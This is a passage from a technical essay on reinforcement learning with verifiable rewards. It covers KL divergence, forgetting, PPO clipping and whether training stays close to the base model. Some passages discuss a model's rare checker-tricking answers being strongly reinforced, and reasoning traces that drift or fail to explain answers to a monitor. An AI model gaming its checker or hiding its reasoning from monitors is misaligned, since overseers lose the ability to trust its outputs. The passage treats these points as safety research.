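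*RL's Razor* bases its theory on rejection sampling, in which a model draws answers and keeps only the correct ones. The kept answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to the model in KL(new ‖ model). If the model is right with probability s, this distance is log(1/s). Reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 moves the model a little towards its own correct answers at each step. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training ends at the closest always-correct distribution that the model can represent.

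The proof of this result assumes that the set of possible models is convex, roughly meaning that any blend of two models is also available, which isn't generally true of neural networks. It also assumes that training runs to completion and that the network can represent the closest solution. If the result held for real networks, training with very small β would reach the exact RLVR solution, and that solution's ratio limit of 1/s would apply in the safety argument without any penalty.

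The theorem also doesn't explain why KL(base ‖ tuned) predicts forgetting best, since it concerns KL(tuned ‖ base). At the theorem's end point, the tuned model never gives wrong answers, so KL(base ‖ tuned) is infinite for any problem the base model sometimes gets wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

### Why imitation can forget more

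In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points and left performance on the other tasks unchanged. The other tasks included two safety tests, so the study's measure of forgetting includes some loss of safe behaviour.

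The contrast seems to conflict with what researchers usually expect from the two directions of KL. They expect SFT to preserve old abilities better because it penalises a model for leaving out anything in its target, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does little to stop the model from dropping parts of its target.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on bell curves. The ideal model has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model in training has only one peak, it has to move that peak away from the old knowledge to reach the new task. In this case SFT forgets slightly less than reinforcement learning. By the time each method had covered 90% of the new peak, SFT had lost 64% of its overlap with the old one and reinforcement learning had lost 70%.

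The result reverses if the model starts with two peaks, one on the old knowledge and one spare. Reinforcement learning moves the spare peak to the new task and leaves the old one almost unchanged. SFT stretches the spare peak, then moves probability from the old peak to cover the new task, and loses 12% of the overlap. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the researchers moved the new task further from the spare peak. A language model that already has many abilities probably resembles the two-peak case more.

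Experiments on language models suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because it uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it trains. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning method learned less than GRPO but forgot a similarly small amount. SFT could also avoid most of the forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing methods with and without incorrect examples. Both studies contradict earlier work by Lai and colleagues, who credited other features of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

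The two studies disagree about how well distance predicts forgetting. The table gives Chen and colleagues' estimates of KL(initial ‖ trained), followed in brackets by the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points. Self-SFT means training on the initial model's own correct answers. Judging by their size, the divergences seem to be totals for whole responses.

| Initial model | Training | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
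|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT | 61.1 (26.2) | 48.4 (28.9) | 1,254.7 (24.2) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Self-SFT | 52.4 (6.9) | 39.3 (34.6) | 796.7 (25.3) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 2.6 (1.6) | 4.1 (0.3) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | SFT | 47.8 (6.2) | 9.2 (11.9) | 846.6 (29.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Self-SFT | 25.0 (3.0) | 3.0 (14.0) | 896.1 (19.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 1.5 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

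For each model and task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But across the table, the correlation between divergence and loss was only 0.52. One GRPO run diverged by 70.6 nats and lost no points, while one Self-SFT run diverged by 3.0 nats and lost 14 points. Part of the scatter may come from sampling, because each divergence was estimated from only 100 examples.

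The Self-SFT rows fit the theory poorly. Self-SFT trains the initial model on its own correct answers, and their distribution is the closest to the initial model's of any that is always correct. A model that matched it exactly would have the smallest KL(trained ‖ initial) possible for an always-correct model. The Self-SFT models instead drifted a long way and forgot a lot. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. Training on data close to a model's own distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to it.

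The table also shows a risk of relying on such figures in a safety argument. If KL(initial ‖ trained) is K, an event that the initial model almost never produces can have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−K) under the trained model. Even for the smallest divergence in the table, 0.4 nats, this limit is 33%. Good results on old benchmarks therefore don't imply a useful limit on rare harms.

### From tokens to whole responses

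In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (February 2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues reported how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model per token. They trained five models to behave safely: a Mistral model and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using gentle to aggressive settings without limiting how far the model could move. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the safety-trained model.

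This distance isn't safe, because scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less. The figure comes from one downstream task, so other training data could move models further.

Divergence adds up over tokens, so 0.3 nats per token comes to 60 nats over a 200-token answer. The table shows how much drift different rates would permit in the worst case for a KL budget.

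| KL per token, nats | Total over 200 tokens, nats | Worst case for a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.29% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 60 | no limit |

At 0.3 nats per token, the divergence no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million event after 47 tokens. After 200 tokens, even an event with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁶ could become certain. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays below one in 10,000 over that length would require about 0.000002 nats per token, which is 150,000 times less. These are worst cases. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on school mathematics to concentrate all its drift on one harmful answer, but the measured divergence can't rule it out.

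Sabbaghi and colleagues prepare a model for later fine-tuning by training it so that even the worst model within a chosen distance of it still earns a good reward. For small distances, this means maximising the average reward minus √(2ρ) times its standard deviation, where ρ is the permitted KL. The deduction is the same as the square-root limit on how far quality can fall, so quality can fall less in a model with consistent rewards. After further training on programming, models prepared this way kept 22% higher accuracy on mathematics than models trained with GRPO. The method protects average reward, so it may not prevent rare harms that have little effect on the average.

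Sparse changes can add up in the same way. Suppose the tuned and base models give identical next-token probabilities at 98% of the positions in a 1,000-token response, and at the other 20 the tuned model raises a token from 50% to 90%. Each of those 20 positions adds 0.37 nats, for a total of 7.4 nats. That would allow an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model to occur 58% of the time under the tuned model. A response with the favoured token at all 20 positions is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, times as likely under the tuned model. The base model would therefore very rarely produce it, even though the two models' predictions match at nearly every position.

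Positions where the divergence is near zero can matter too. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0035, far below the 0.1 threshold that Meng and colleagues used to identify large shifts. But if a tuned model made this change at every position, more than 99.9% of its 1,000-token responses would contain the token at least once, compared with about 0.1% of the base model's.

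## Whether reinforcement learning leads beyond what the base model could produce

A developer who trains without a KL penalty may still have a reason to expect the tuned model to stay close to its base. Reinforcement learning scores only answers that the model itself writes, so training would only reinforce what the base model could already produce. This is the support argument, named after the support of a distribution, the set of outputs it produces with non-zero probability. If this argument is right, the tuned model can't produce a harmful output that the base model couldn't, and developers need neither a penalty nor a measurement of drift.

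### Reach within a number of samples

Taken literally, the argument rules out no text. A language model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every text has some probability. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens does set some probabilities to zero, but training can raise a token's probability above the cutoff.

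*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a question as within a model's reach if at least one of n sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability s, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A question that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a 2.5% chance of counting as within reach when n is 256, and 56% when n is 8,192.

Any claim about what a model can produce thus depends on n, the number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Their claims are about numbers of attempts that a developer could practically make.

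### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one of their own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

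Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success after hundreds of attempts, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Base models also succeeded after many attempts in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

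They also claim that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution, partly based on perplexity, which is the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token. On two competition problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20. If one decisive token changed from a near-certain choice to a one-in-a-million choice, the perplexity would rise only to 1.22, but the base model would almost never write the solution.

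The main counter-evidence came from ProRL, the recipe that periodically replaces its reference model during a long training run. Its developers argued that base models match the trained models only where pretraining had already made them strong, and that longer training on other kinds of problems expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues tested this on the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They compared each trained model with its starting model question by question, because two models can solve the same number of questions but different ones.

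| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, two tests of that same model, each with 4,096 attempts, would disagree about the question 47% of the time. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses, but it could easily explain 16 gains and 23 losses.

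The results on individual tasks partly support both sides. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% to the starting model's 40%. On three other puzzle types, the ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. RLVR can therefore make some problems practical to solve. In these tests, it more often made the starting model's occasional successes reliable, and it lost some of the rare ones.

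ProRL's starting model had already been distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's answers, so going beyond it is not the same as going beyond the base model. All these experiments also used fairly small models, and most tasks required one self-contained answer. They therefore provide less evidence about agents that act over dozens of turns, where each reply from a tool or website can put the model in a new situation. Yue and colleagues suggest that a lack of such interaction may be one reason RLVR has not found new strategies the way reinforcement learning did in Go and Atari games.

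### Problems that give no training signal

The limit comes partly from how GRPO computes its updates. It samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of its groups of eight answers will contain a correct one. Meanwhile, updates from other problems may remove its ability to solve this one, which would help to explain the losses above.

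Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues then sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what each model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit before continuing with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'.

The support argument does not cover this result, because the teacher's solutions are not the model's own samples. But the result makes the argument harder to apply to finished products. Solutions to about 60 problems were enough to prepare the model for a substantial expansion, and developers commonly fine-tune on other models' answers before reinforcement learning begins. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike RLVR, raised the whole pass@k curve. Ordinary SFT did the same in many of the comparisons by Wu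 and colleagues. On Minerva, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for an SFT model, but with 256 attempts it scored 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for the SFT model.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Rewarding one answer changes the probability of others, including some that the model has never written, because the same network parameters produce every text. This contradicts another assumption of the support argument, that training changes the probabilities of only the texts it scores.

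In the harmful plan described earlier, the reference model takes each of the ten steps with probability 0.1, so it almost never completes the plan. If the individual steps are useful in ordinary work, training on easier tasks may reward each step separately and raise its probability to 0.9. The trained model would then complete all ten steps 35% of the time, even though no training sample contained the full plan.

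Researchers disagree about how readily reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues trained models on separate functions, held back examples that applied one function to the result of another, and found that reinforcement learning could teach the combination. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result on chains of finite-field calculations, where each step uses the result of the previous one. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five steps when the SFT data included two-step chains, but brought no improvement when it didn't, even though the model could do each step separately.

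Qu suggests that whether reinforcement learning leads beyond the base model depends on what the model can do before training. If the model already produces complete solutions at a usable rate, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, it may get no reward to learn from. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models that could perform every component reliably still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to start learning.

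This account fits most of the results, and it narrows the support argument to a more defensible claim, that reinforcement learning on one hard task is unlikely to succeed if the model never completes that task. The safety argument would also have to rule out any way of learning the harmful task through easier ones, and a real training run contains thousands of tasks that may share steps with it.

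### Rare behaviour within reach

Even if the sceptics are right that RLVR only makes existing behaviour more frequent, the support argument does not rule out that training could turn a harm the base model produces once in 10,000 answers into the usual answer. Qu's category of amplification includes solutions that the model finds once in 100,000 attempts.

A training run also samples far more answers than any evaluation of the base model. *DAPO* (2025), which describes the penalty-free variant of GRPO from the previous section, sampled 8,192 answers per round, 16 for each of 512 problems. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear about once every 122 rounds. If it earned a reward, for example by tricking the checker, while the other 15 answers failed, its advantage would be 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer in a group where half the answers are correct. Dividing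 by the standard deviation thus gives rare successes an especially large push, which helps with hard mathematics but also reinforces rare forms of cheating.

### How small updates add up

Most of these methods limit the change in each update, but not the total change. If each of 50 updates multiplies a probability by 1.2, the total factor is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and a behaviour that appeared in one in a million answers then appears in about 0.9% of them. Fewer updates may be enough when the limit applies to single tokens. A behaviour marked by ten distinctive tokens can then become 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely in one update, and five such updates give the same factor of 9,100. The early increases may come slowly, since the model has to produce the behaviour by chance before training can reward it, but each increase shortens the average wait for the next sample.

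The figure of 1.2 comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO takes its updates. For each sampled token, PPO computes the ratio of the current model's probability to that of the model that generated the batch. It then maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

where the clipped ratio is the ratio moved to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The usual ε is 0.2. For a token with an advantage of 1, the objective grows with the ratio up to 1.2 and then stays at 1.2, whether the ratio is 1.3 or 300. That token therefore gives training no reason to push its probability any further.

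Clipping keeps only the clipped term in the objective between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, although *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes it as keeping the ratio itself in that range. The actual ratio can go higher, and the objective doesn't penalize the excess or push the ratio back down. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, so clipping has no effect on the first update, however large it is. Later updates can move a token's ratio past the limit because other tokens share its parameters. Tokens that the model didn't sample have no term in the objective.

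*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model for businesses, describes abnormally large probability ratios between the new and old models on some samples during large-scale training. These ratios are especially disruptive for tokens with a negative advantage, because PPO leaves them unclipped and a single token can dominate the update. The developers clip these ratios too, which makes training more stable but also removes the gradient that would lower a bad token's probability after it has risen too far.

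Clipping matters for keeping training stable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports experiments in which a simple method without clipping collapsed, while methods with the same clipping range performed almost identically whether or not they reweighted old samples by the ratio. But training can be stable in this sense and still move the model far from where it started, because each new batch resets the ratios to 1.

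Some developers have loosened the upper clipping limit, which restricts rare outputs most. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. A token at 90% would reach it at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. *DAPO* raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster and the model's answers stay varied. Raised to the 50th power, 1.28 is about 229,000, or 25 times the result for 1.2.

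Lambert describes a newer method, DPPO, that ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much in absolute terms. The absolute change serves as an estimate of total variation. He calls the probability ratio for a single token a noisy estimate of how far the model has moved, and notes that it can become very large for very unlikely tokens. Absolute differences are steadier, but, like total variation itself, they allow large relative increases in the probability of rare outputs. A limit of 0.01 would stop a token from rising from 50% to 52% but allow another to rise from one in a million to nearly 1%.

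### Training without a penalty

Without a cap on accumulated updates, the KL penalty would be the only part of the objective that measures drift from the start of training. Several open recipes omit this penalty, including those in *DAPO*, *Yuan3.0 Flash*, *Olmo 3* (2025, on an openly documented family of models) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026, on a model for science and mathematics). TMax, a 2026 recipe that Lambert helped develop for command-line agents, also omits it.

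| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | None | Long reasoning takes the model far from its start, so the restriction is unnecessary |
| ProRL | Kept, with reference resets | Sustains exploration in long runs |
| *Olmo 3* | None | Allows freer updates, with no over-optimisation or instability |
| *Yuan3.0 Flash* | None | Builds on *DAPO* |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | Two models did not fit in the memory of two GPUs |
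| TMax | None | A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward |

Most of these engineering reasons are good. A checker with an answer key is harder to exploit than a reward model, so over-optimisation, the original reason for the penalty, is less of a concern. But *DAPO* treats a large drift as normal and concludes that there is no point in restricting it, which would worry anyone who relied on closeness to the base model.

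Keeping a penalty doesn't guarantee much either. Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001 and got similar single-attempt accuracy but a much lower pass@128. With rewards of 0 and 1, the penalty for drifting 1,000 nats is then only as large as the reward for one extra correct answer, so it should make little difference. It is unclear why it made coverage worse. Resetting the reference model weakens larger penalties too, because successive runs act like one run with a smaller β, as shown earlier.

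Developers can record drift without penalising it. Lambert shows the public logs of a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B that started from the base model, without SFT, and had no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbed while the estimated KL divergence from the base model rose and then fluctuated. He calls this shape healthy, which is fair as a check for bugs or a broken model. But a flat KL curve doesn't mean that the model has stopped changing, because the model can come to differ from the base in new ways while the divergence stays the same.

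Such figures are harder to find for the models of 2026. Lambert's survey of GLM-5, the Kimi models and TMax gives no distance from a base model for any of them, and training without a reference model doesn't produce one as a by-product. A developer can still measure the distance afterwards without holding both models in memory at once, by saving the tuned model's answers and their probabilities, unloading it, and then scoring the same answers with the base model. Outsiders can do this only if the developer has released both models.

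People who discuss AI safety online disagree about how much protection is lost without the penalty. A standard worry is that a powerful optimiser, told to get someone out of a burning building, might blow the building up. Some hope that modern training makes this less likely even without a penalty, because it shifts probability in small steps towards actions that the model has tried and that have worked. The model should then learn to use the front door long before it learns to use explosives. This hope is reasonable for strategies that the model never tries, but much less so for one that it stumbles on once and gets rewarded for. Small changes in the probabilities of actions can also cause large changes in outcomes.

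### The language of reasoning traces

Models trained with RLVR usually write a long reasoning trace before the answer. Developers hope to monitor models by reading these traces, which works only if the traces stay readable and reflect how the model reaches its answers. The checker scores the final answer, and GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. When a trace leads to a correct answer, training therefore also reinforces any stray foreign words or garbled sentences in it.

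*DAPO* reports, without giving a rate, that excessively long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, and it traces part of the problem to how GRPO averages its loss. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer. GRPO therefore penalizes garbled text in very long wrong answers only lightly. Giving every token the same weight made the growth in length healthier. The fault was in how the loss was averaged, and the result doesn't show that models benefit from writing gibberish.

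Mixed languages may also have causes other than reinforcement learning. Rosmine's SFT models also produced stray foreign characters, at a rate that depended heavily on the sampling temperature. Attributing strange language to RLVR would require comparing the model before and after training at the same temperature, on the same prompts and at similar lengths.

A KL budget is a poor guide to this kind of drift. If the base model would switch from English to Chinese at a given point once in 1,000 times, a tuned model that always switches there adds 6.9 nats to the divergence. The rest of the trace can then be in Chinese and add almost nothing more, because the base model is also likely to continue in Chinese after the switch. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment kept its divergence low in the same way. More varied wording also doesn't imply more varied conclusions. Wu and colleagues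 found that in some RLVR models, each token became less predictable on average while the final answers became more uniform.

Readable reasoning traces can also fail to explain a model's answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests traces in two ways. The first test cuts the trace short at successive points and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes, since an answer that stays the same without the reasoning probably didn't depend on it. The second gives the trace to another model to check whether it points clearly to one answer. Rewarding correct answers alone did not ensure good results on either test, so the researchers tried adding rewards for what the two tests measure. A trace in fluent English may therefore stay close to the base model's style but give a monitor little information about why the model answered as it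 did.
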